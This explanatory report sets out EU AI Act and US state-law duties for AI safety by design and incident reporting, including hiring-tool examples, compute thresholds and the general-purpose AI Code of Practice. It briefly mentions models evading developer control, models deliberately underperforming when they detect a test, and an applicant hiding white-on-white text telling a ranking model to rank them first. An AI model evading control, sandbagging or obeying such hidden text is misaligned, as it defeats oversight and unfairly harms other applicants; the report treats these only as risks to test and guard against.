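# Safety-by-design and incident-handling duties for advanced AI in the European Union and US states

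## What are these duties, and whom do they cover?

Safety-by-design and incident-handling duties are legal obligations on companies that develop, sell or use advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Safety by design is the duty to find and reduce a system's risks while building it, before relying on warnings or on repair after harm. Incident handling is the duty to detect a harmful or dangerous event, contain it, report it to an authority, investigate it and correct the cause. In the European Union (EU), both duties come mainly from the AI Act, in force since August 2024. In the United States, they come from state laws. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most powerful AI models, and several states have laws on chatbots.

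Car makers have had the same two duties for decades. A manufacturer must design brakes that meet a safety standard before it sells the car. If the brakes later fail, it must tell the regulator, warn the owners and recall the cars. A prompt recall does not excuse a failure to test the brakes before sale. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state's House, likened its safeguards to those for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported.

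### From machines to models

Safety by design comes from product-safety law. The EU's machinery rules require the maker to first remove hazards through the design itself, for instance by placing a blade out of reach, then put guards around the hazards that remain, and rely on instructions and warnings only for what is left. The AI Act follows the same order. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, restates that the Act applies alongside existing product law for AI inside products such as medical devices.

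This method depends on knowing what the product is for. The Omnibus follows the same logic. An AI component of a machine now counts as a "safety component" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so a feature that only adds convenience or speed does not qualify. A foundation model, the kind of general model behind today's chatbots, has no single purpose. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines it partly by its "generality of output" and its adaptability to many distinct tasks. Nobody can list the hazards of such a model as they could for a saw. The model also changes after release, as the developer retrains it and customers adapt it and connect it to other software, and users discover prompts that get around its safeguards.

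The Omnibus widens what a provider must foresee. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. Those safeguards must include correcting misuse that users report, so the ban involves both safety by design and incident handling.

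The American state laws leave more of the design to the company. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The largest developers write their own safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit severe risks, and the law then binds them to it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, describes a bargain in which companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while public bodies get the means to check that evidence. Incident reports matter more under such a scheme than under brake regulation, because they are among the few ways a government can learn that a company's own safeguards were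 too weak.

### Uses, models and conversations

The laws attach these duties to different things, and much confusion about who is covered goes back to that.

Under the AI Act, whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its use, not its size. Annex III covers stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It therefore includes a small program that ranks job applicants but not a far more powerful one that sorts holiday photographs. Annex I lists product laws, and AI that serves as a safety component under those laws can also be high-risk. The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies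 to providers wherever they are based, so long as they place the system or model on the EU market.

The most capable models are covered regardless of how people use them. The EU calls them general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the three states call them frontier models. Both the EU and the states use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training, as a proxy for capability. The reasoning is that nobody can predict which of a model's many uses will turn out to be dangerous, but the developer knows roughly how much computing power it has bought.

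Consumer chatbots form a separate class, regulated because of who uses them. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, noted in October 2025 that states were considering bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment alongside bills on frontier models. California's SB 243 is one of the companion chatbot laws. Such a law can cover a chatbot that runs on a modest model and does nothing on the high-risk list, because lonely adults or children confide in it.

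A single company can meet all of these tests, for instance if it trains a very large model, sells a hiring tool built on that model and runs a chatbot that teenagers use.

### The numerical tests

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission may designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

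The states' compute threshold is ten times the EU's and leaves less discretion. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who trains one. In California, a company qualifies as soon as it starts training with the intention of using that much compute, so coverage can begin before the model exists. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three statutes and finds the same thresholds in each.

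An invented company shows how the tests come apart. Suppose it has 300 million dollars in revenue and trains a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

If the company offers this model in the EU, the model is presumed to have systemic risk, regardless of the company's modest revenue. It is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois because it used less than a quarter of the compute that the definition requires.

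Suppose the company then trains a successor with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes the company a frontier developer in all three states. It must publish a short transparency report for each new model and report "critical safety incidents", the state laws' term for events that developers must report. It still does not need a safety framework, because its revenue is too low. If a corporation with revenue of five billion dollars buys it, the affiliate rule makes the company a large frontier developer, even though it has trained nothing new. A bank that only licenses the model to score loan applicants has no duties under the frontier laws, even if its revenue is far higher than the corporation's, but in the EU it is the deployer of a high-risk system.

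It is less clear whether SB 53 covers a company that fine-tunes a model somebody else trained. The law adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute used for modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that anyone who slightly alters a model already above the compute threshold becomes a frontier developer, or that the law covers only developers who build on their own earlier work.

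Compute is a rough proxy for danger, because better training methods can produce a dangerous model below the threshold. The California legislature acknowledged this in the statute, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The final text instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and the legislature decides whether to act on them. California's test is therefore slower to adjust than the EU's, but easier for companies to plan around.

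### Catastrophic risk

In the state laws the safety framework is concerned with catastrophic risk, and the term is narrower than it sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

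- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, had a human done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. They also do not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

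New York defines the third item more narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the evasion of control must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is partly circular because the definition uses the term it defines, so regulators or courts will have to decide what it means.

The words "single incident" could exclude some very large losses. Suppose fraudsters use a model to steal 2,000 dollars from each of a million people. The losses total two billion dollars, but it is doubtful that a million thefts count as one incident, and if people direct the model throughout, the condition about missing oversight is not met either. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself also falls well outside the definition, though the chatbot laws address that harm. The EU's definition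 of systemic risk covers large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that stems from a model's high-impact capabilities, with no fixed threshold for deaths or financial losses.

### From voluntary promises to statute

Before these duties became law, sixteen leading developers agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. By 2025 the California legislature described such frameworks as an industry best practice, but found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. The state's first attempt at binding rules was SB 1047, which Goodwin (2025), a law firm, calls a stricter version of the later act, SB 53. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and people still dispute the effects of the veto. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was meant to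 put its recommendations into law. Legislators narrowed the bill by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits planned for 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a rewritten version, much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that included the independent audits California had dropped.

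### Dates and regulators

While the states were adding duties, the EU was postponing some. The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, delayed them. Its preamble cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

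The delay applies to only part of the Act. Duties for general-purpose models kept their start date of August 2025. The transparency rules, which require that people be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine or machine-made content, have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes. The table covers the AI Act and the frontier-model laws; chatbot laws have their own dates in each state.

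| Law and duty | Regulator | Start | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | National authorities | 2 February 2025; new bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 | In force |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | AI Office, part of the European Commission | 2 August 2025 | In force |
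| EU AI Act: transparency | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | 2 August 2026; for marking the output of generators already on the market, 2 December 2026 | In force |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems by use (Annex III) | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Postponed |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems under product laws (Annex I) | National authorities | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Postponed |
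| California SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); attorney general | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS); attorney general | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: ownership disclosure, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
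| Illinois: safety framework and independent audit | As above | 1 January 2028 | Signed, not yet in force |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the 2028 date only for the framework and the audit, so transparency and incident reports are due with the rest of the Act in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary can be read as delaying those reports until 2028 as well.

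The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime by moving it to the part of Annex I where sector law governs. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

High-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that a provider first sells in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, which gives providers some reason to release early and avoid major changes. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

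## What must be designed into a high-risk system?

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's design rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left most of their substance unchanged. A company that wants to sell such a system in 2028 has to build it to these rules from the start. The duties fall mainly on the provider. The European Commission publishes the amended text online.

For example, a provider's software might read job applications and rank the applicants for an employer, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. A provider may sometimes conclude that an Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk requirements, but it must document that assessment and register the system, as the European Parliament and Council confirm in the Omnibus. This provider cannot use the exemption because its software profiles people, and the Act treats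 every Annex III system that does so as high-risk.

### Finding the risks

The first requirement an engineer meets is Article 9, which requires a risk-management process that runs for the system's whole life. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out four steps. First, the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Second, it estimates how serious the risks are in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Third, it adds any risks revealed by data gathered after sale. Fourth, it adopts measures against the risks.

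When used as intended, the ranking tool may mark down women or people with career breaks because the model learned to do so from past hiring decisions. A foreseeable misuse is an employer rejecting everyone below fiftieth place without reading their applications. The provider must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18, which matters if employers use it to fill apprenticeships. This step produces a risk register, which lists each risk with its estimated likelihood and severity.

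Article 9 is not entirely clear about whether providers must take measures against risks from misuse. The fourth step calls for measures against the risks found in the first step, which covers only intended use. But a later paragraph on choosing measures refers to all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, which appears to include misuse. A cautious provider will assume that it does. Article 9 also covers only risks that development, design or technical information can reasonably reduce, so a provider need not address an employer's general hostility to older workers, but may have to address a filter that makes it easy to act on that hostility.

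### Design first, warnings last

Article 9 follows the same order as the machinery rules, with some qualifications. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, then add controls where appropriate, and finally give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training.

For the ranking tool, the first step means reconsidering what the model learns from. A model trained on past hiring decisions will reproduce the habits of the people who made them. The provider could instead train it on the results of work-sample tests and delete inputs such as photographs, birth dates and the length of career breaks. Some risk will remain, since the name of a school or sports club can still suggest an applicant's sex. So the provider adds controls, such as an alarm when shortlisting rates for men and women diverge at a particular employer, and a block on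 automatic rejection. It then explains any remaining risk in the instructions and in a training session for recruiters. A provider that knew about the career-break problem and only warned employers of it would fall short of Article 9, because it could have deleted the input. The provider records its decisions in a plan that matches measures to risks and explains why it chose a control or a warning over a redesign wherever it did so.

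The provider must then test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set beforehand. Suppose it decides that shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women may differ by at most three percentage points, and that it wants 95% confidence in the result. It runs 1,000 applications from each group, and the tool shortlists 250 men and 240 women. The gap is one point. But the margin of error on a sample of that size is about 3.8 points:

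1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000) ≈ 0.038

The true gap could therefore be as large as 4.8 points, so the tool fails the provider's own test. With 5,000 applications from each group and the same rates, the margin shrinks to 1.7 points, the largest plausible gap is 2.7 points, and the tool passes. The test report should show the threshold, the date the provider set it, and the sample size. Setting the threshold in advance stops the provider from choosing whichever measure makes the finished tool look good. But the Act does not say what the threshold should be, and a provider that had picked six points would have passed even with the smaller sample.

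### What counts as acceptable?

The risk that remains after all the measures, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The wording does not specify who judges this, but in practice the provider does, at least until an authority disagrees.

If 100,000 women a year apply through the tool and it shortlists them at a rate two percentage points below equally qualified men, about 2,000 women miss a shortlist they would otherwise have made. The provider might answer that human recruiters do worse. Article 9 does not settle whether that comparison is a defence, or whether the right baseline is the best tool on the market or no gap at all. It also does not specify how to weigh different harms against each other, so a provider whose redesign helps women but lowers accuracy for applicants with foreign qualifications has to make that judgement itself.

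The Commission's 2021 proposal was worded more strictly, requiring design measures to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised that standard as unworkable, since a provider can nearly always do a little more. They preferred a reasonableness test that weighs costs and benefits openly, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. The final Act moved closer to their position by replacing "possible" with "technically feasible" and asking for an "appropriate balance" among measures. But it gives job applicants no say in which risks a provider may accept on their behalf.

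### Data, logs and instructions

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will be used. If a provider trained its tool on applications to Paris banks but intends it for hospitals in rural Poland, it would have to show that the data suit those hospitals or collect more. The provider must record where the data came from, what it assumes they measure, which gaps it found and how it looked for bias. Article 10 specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs, which would include the ranking tool if the people it shortlists become the "successful hires" in next year's training data.

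Checking for bias can require information that data-protection law normally restricts, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases. The Omnibus moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to the makers of other AI systems and models, still only where strictly necessary. Including deployers fills a gap, because an employer's own settings can introduce a bias that the provider never sees.

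Article 12 also requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically over its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, part of the law firm's guide to the Act, the logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. A useful log for the ranking tool would store the model version, the score, the employer's settings and any change the recruiter made to the order. Without the model version, nobody could later work out whether an update caused a fall in women's scores.

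Article 13 requires instructions for use that tell the deployer what the system is for, how accurate it is and by which measure, which known circumstances can create risks, and how to oversee the system and handle its logs. The ranking tool's instructions might state that the provider has not validated it for applicants under 18, and give its error rates for each language in which people apply. They also record the last of Article 9's three kinds of measure, so an auditor can compare the instructions with the risk plan and ask why the provider could not have redesigned the system instead of giving a particular warning.

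### People who can overrule the system

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The provider can build oversight into the product, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. In areas such as law enforcement, this requirement does not apply where it is disproportionate under the law.

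The ranking tool could show the recruiter why it placed each applicant where it did, and let the recruiter reorder the list without asking a manager. Recruiters may not use these features. A busy recruiter with 400 applications can be aware of automation bias and still read only the first twenty. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which take few resources but may miss whether oversight works, with experiments on real users, which take more resources and depend heavily on context. A checklist would confirm that the tool has an override button. An experiment would place, say, fifty strong applications near the bottom of the list and count how many the recruiters find. Article 14 does not expressly require the experiment, but without it a provider would probably struggle to show that people can oversee the tool "effectively".

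Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means that the system copes with errors and odd inputs, such as a scanned application with its columns out of order. Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks particular to AI. For example, an applicant might hide white text on a white page telling the model to rank them first, and the provider should try such tricks before release. This step produces accuracy figures for the instructions and a report on the attacks the provider tried. A system that meets the EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements as far as its declaration of conformity under that act covers them, so the provider may be able to reuse that work.

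### From paperwork to market

The quality-management system is meant to keep these measures in place when staff leave and new versions are released. Article 17 requires written policies and procedures with thirteen parts, including design, testing, data management, changes to the system, risk management, the reporting of serious incidents, and the responsibilities of managers and staff. Small providers can scale these down, and the Omnibus extended a simplified route, previously open only to the smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized companies. Under Article 17, every provider must still meet the level of protection that the Act requires.

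Before sale, the provider must show that the system conforms. For most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, Article 43 prescribes internal control, in which the provider assesses itself without an outside body. Under Annex VI, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the provider verifies its quality-management system against Article 17, examines the technical documentation against the design requirements, and checks that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity. If nobody inside the company questioned an acceptable gap of six points, this procedure does not require anyone outside to review it. The Commission can later require outside assessment for these systems, depending partly on how well self-assessment works and whether enough assessors exist.

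A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. Our provider could state in that first assessment that the tool will adjust its weights each month within set limits. Replacing the language model would be much harder to cover in such a plan.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) treats monitoring after sale as an ongoing part of conformity. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still meets the design rules. If the provider finds from a year of logs that older applicants have slipped down the rankings at hospitals, it adds that finding to the risk register and begins the cycle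 again. A serious incident also triggers separate reporting duties under Article 73. Access to data is the weak point, since Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. A provider whose customers do not share their hiring outcomes will learn little about bias from the rankings alone.

### The missing standards

Words such as "appropriate", "sufficiently representative" and "acceptable" need technical detail. The EU usually supplies it through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gains legal force after the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC publish it and the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if it passes, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the system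 breaches the requirements the standard covers has to show why.

The work ran late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) took an "exceptional and temporary measure". If the consultation on a draft went well, they would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition. The standard on quality management came first. According to the law firm CMS's commentary, *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, it turns Article 17 into controls that a company can implement and an auditor can check. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) lists the standard's adoption on 12 July 2026 and no later step. The standard on risk management, which matters most for the meaning of "acceptable", went out for consultation only in May 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026). The logging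 standard followed the same month, and CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists its planned publication date as 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months for the Commission's review and for providers to adapt before the first high-risk rules start.

Until standards arrive, some authorities are offering guidance, such as the practical recommendations in the *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Such guidance helps a company prepare but carries no presumption of conformity. People also disagree about who should write the standards. In a case before the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, the complainant had questioned the Commission about transparency at the two standards bodies and the range of experts on their AI committee. Who writes the standards matters more here than it would for a purely technical standard,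 because a standard on risk management may end up determining how much discrimination a provider can tolerate.

### Was the delay justified?

The European Parliament and Council argued that, because standards and national authorities were both late, keeping the date of August 2026 would have jeopardised the rules' effective application and raised costs without good reason. Under Article 43, a maker of biometric systems may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state. Manufacturers of some products with AI inside may likewise skip outside assessment only if they have applied the relevant standards in full. Had the rules started on time, without the standards in place, these companies would all have needed assessors at once, while the national systems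 for approving those assessors were also behind schedule.

This argument is much weaker for hiring tools. Providers of these tools assess their own compliance whether or not a standard exists, and nothing stopped them from testing for bias or keeping logs in 2026. They lacked certainty that an authority would accept their choices. Waiting for that certainty gives providers sixteen more months to sell tools in Europe that rank applicants without meeting the Act's design rules, although discrimination and data-protection law still apply. Companies that invested early in compliance also lose part of their lead over those that waited.

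In November 2025, the European Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the readiness of standards and other support, with the current dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and Council made those dates fixed. Companies can now plan around them, but the rules will start whether or not the standards are ready, unless legislators postpone them again. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is to have its support measures in place in time to avoid further delays. Two of its deadlines are tight. Guidance for makers of AI inside regulated products is due by 1 August 2027, and the template for monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin.

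### Colorado tries prevention, then notice

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the EU's approach with American law on the same kinds of system, which has relied more on voluntary guidance, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework. Colorado came closest to the EU's approach. Its AI Act of 2024 was the first US law to place broad obligations on developers and deployers of high-risk AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It would have required an employer using our ranking tool to run a risk-management programme and write impact assessments, which are studies of what the tool might do to the people it ranks.

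Colorado never enforced the act. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the company x.AI challenged it in court and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, weeks before the original was due to take effect on 30 June. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the new regime as lighter-touch and notes that it drops several key requirements.

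SB 189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it. The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) includes rankings and scores among the covered outputs, so the law still covers the hiring tool.

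The main loss is the duty to look for discrimination before it happens. Scace contrasts the old act's steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination with the new one's focus on notice. Each notice goes to a single applicant, and a woman whom the tool ranks sixtieth cannot tell from her own result whether it ranks women lower in general. Only someone who sees thousands of results can detect that pattern, and SB 189 no longer requires the employer to carry out the assessment that would make the employer check for it.

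Supporters of the change can argue that businesses are more likely to accept the new law. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports broad support from both parties and quotes the state senator who sponsored the replacement, Robert Rodriguez, calling the earlier effort "pretty aggressive" and himself perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time". According to Holland & Knight, SB 189 also adds a liability rule that voids contract clauses under which one party would cover another for the latter's own discriminatory acts involving these tools. Vendors and employers can therefore no longer use such clauses to pass the cost of their own discrimination to each other, so both have a financial reason to test the tools even without a duty to do so. How strong that reason is will depend on how often rejected applicants find out enough to sue. The 2024 act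 never took effect, so nobody can compare the two laws on results.

### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut chose a notice requirement from the start. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that employers must tell workers and job applicants when an automated tool makes an employment decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. The notice must cover the types of personal data the tool uses and their sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026), and an employer may contract with the tool's developer to supply the notice. These duties apply to tools that employers deploy on or after 1 October 2027.

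Holland & Knight (2026) note that SB 5's employment rules do not require risk assessments or internal governance. However, the law sets up a state-supervised pilot for independent bodies that verify AI systems, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*. The pilot might eventually provide some of the outside checking that the EU's self-assessment for hiring tools lacks. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 5, so an applicant who never received a notice cannot sue under it. She can still bring an ordinary discrimination claim, and the employer cannot use its reliance on the software as a defense.

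## What must makers of the most capable models do under EU law?

Article 55 of the AI Act attaches duties to general-purpose models with systemic risk themselves, because their providers cannot design for a single use as the provider of a hiring tool can. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against digital and physical intrusion. Providers of models that were on the market before these duties began in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

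The passage of Article 55 quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", but does not specify which tests to run or what results would be too dangerous. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the procedure. Its Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments and applies only to models with systemic risk.

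The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under its duties, according to a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page for the chapter. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. If the threshold doesn't change, a procedure meant for a few leading laboratories will reach many smaller companies whose models are well behind the frontier. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

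### What signing changes

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of such a model must comply with Article 55. The European Commission and the member states endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, and formally approved it on 1 August 2025, according to the law firm Skadden (2025). For companies that sign the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

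According to CSET and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), following the Code gives a provider a "presumption of conformity", the same advantage that harmonised standards give the maker of a high-risk system. Under the Code's own, weaker wording, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a company that followed the Code had breached Article 55, although it would have to explain why a procedure it had endorsed was not enough.

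A company that does not sign the Code must show compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests comparing those measures with the Code's in a gap analysis, and warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### From framework to model report

The table shows what the first eight commitments require. The ninth covers serious incidents, with first reports due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The tenth covers record-keeping and public summaries.

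| Commitment | What the provider produces | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | A safety framework with risk tiers, planned safeguards and forecasts | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release; the AI Office gets it within five business days of internal approval |
| 2. Identification | A list of systemic risks, with scenarios for each | Before release, and again when the model report needs a full update |
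| 3. Analysis | Test results and estimates of probability and severity | As above, with lighter tests during development and monitoring after release |
| 4. Acceptance | A reasoned finding on each risk and on the overall risk | Before going ahead |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Safeguards that hold up against deliberate attack | Throughout the model's life |
| 6. Security mitigations | A security goal and the measures that meet it | Until the provider deletes the model or lets the public download it |
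| 7. Model report | The evidence and reasons for going ahead | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
| 8. Responsibility | Named roles for managing systemic risk | Described in the framework |

The safety framework covers the company's models in general, while a model report covers a particular model. Besides the risk tiers, the framework must set out the safeguards each tier would require and the points during development, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which the company will run quick extra tests. The company must also forecast in the framework when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability. It helps the company prepare the safeguards in time and lets the AI Office know when to pay attention.

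The company must review the framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests its safeguards are too weak. The review covers whether the framework is good enough and whether the company has followed it.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Signatories identify risks in two ways. The first is an open search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives many examples, among them mental health, discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. The second is a fixed list of four risks that every signatory must assess, whatever its own search turns up:

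- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to cause an attack or accident with such materials, or makes the result much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
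- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes this list as a compromise after a dispute over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to risks such as discrimination. It criticises the four listed risks as mostly traditional AI-safety concerns that barely touch fundamental rights. A provider cannot dismiss a listed risk such as cyber offence as irrelevant to its model, but it can conclude from its own search that discrimination is not a systemic risk, and then none of the later steps apply to discrimination.

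The provider writes scenarios for each risk. In a cyber offence scenario, for example, a criminal group with little technical skill might use the model to break into regional hospitals and encrypt their patient records. The provider then uses incident databases, expert interviews and tests of the model to gather evidence about how likely and how harmful this would be. The final estimate may be a figure, such as a probability range and a cost in euros, or only a word such as "moderate".

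The Code is stricter about the tests themselves. Other researchers must be able to reproduce them, and the results must fairly reflect how the model behaves outside the laboratory. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities, at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could, and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since criminals who steal the model or bypass its refusals would be using something similar. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

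### Tiers and margins, worked through for cyber offence

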